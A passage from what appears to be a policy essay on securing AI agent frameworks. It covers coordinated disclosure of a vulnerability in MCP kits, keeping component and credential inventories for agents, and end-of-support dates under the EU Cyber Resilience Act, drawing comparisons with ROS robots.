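Using one coordinator for all implementations is also worth copying, but the job would be much harder. CISA had six DDS vendors to contact, while OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects, too many to negotiate with individually. A coordinator could work with the maintainers of the kits and the largest products, then publish one advisory that software can check against each project's dependencies.

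That comparison requires an inventory of components, because a company that knows only that it runs GPT Researcher could easily miss a warning about the MCP kits. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep an inventory that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies. For GPT Researcher, that might include LangChain's adapter but omit the MCP code underneath. An agent's inventory should also list the remote servers it uses and the credentials they hold, because Drift's customers could not have learned about their stolen tokens from a list of installed packages.

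ROS developers publish an end-of-support date for each version, which gives owners time to replace the software or isolate the robot. Support for the last version of ROS 1 ended in May 2025, so a robot that still runs it cannot expect official fixes for newly discovered flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to state such a date and, in most cases, to provide at least five years of support. Agent frameworks change much faster than robots, and a team that has pinned an old version needs to know when the maintainers will stop fixing it.
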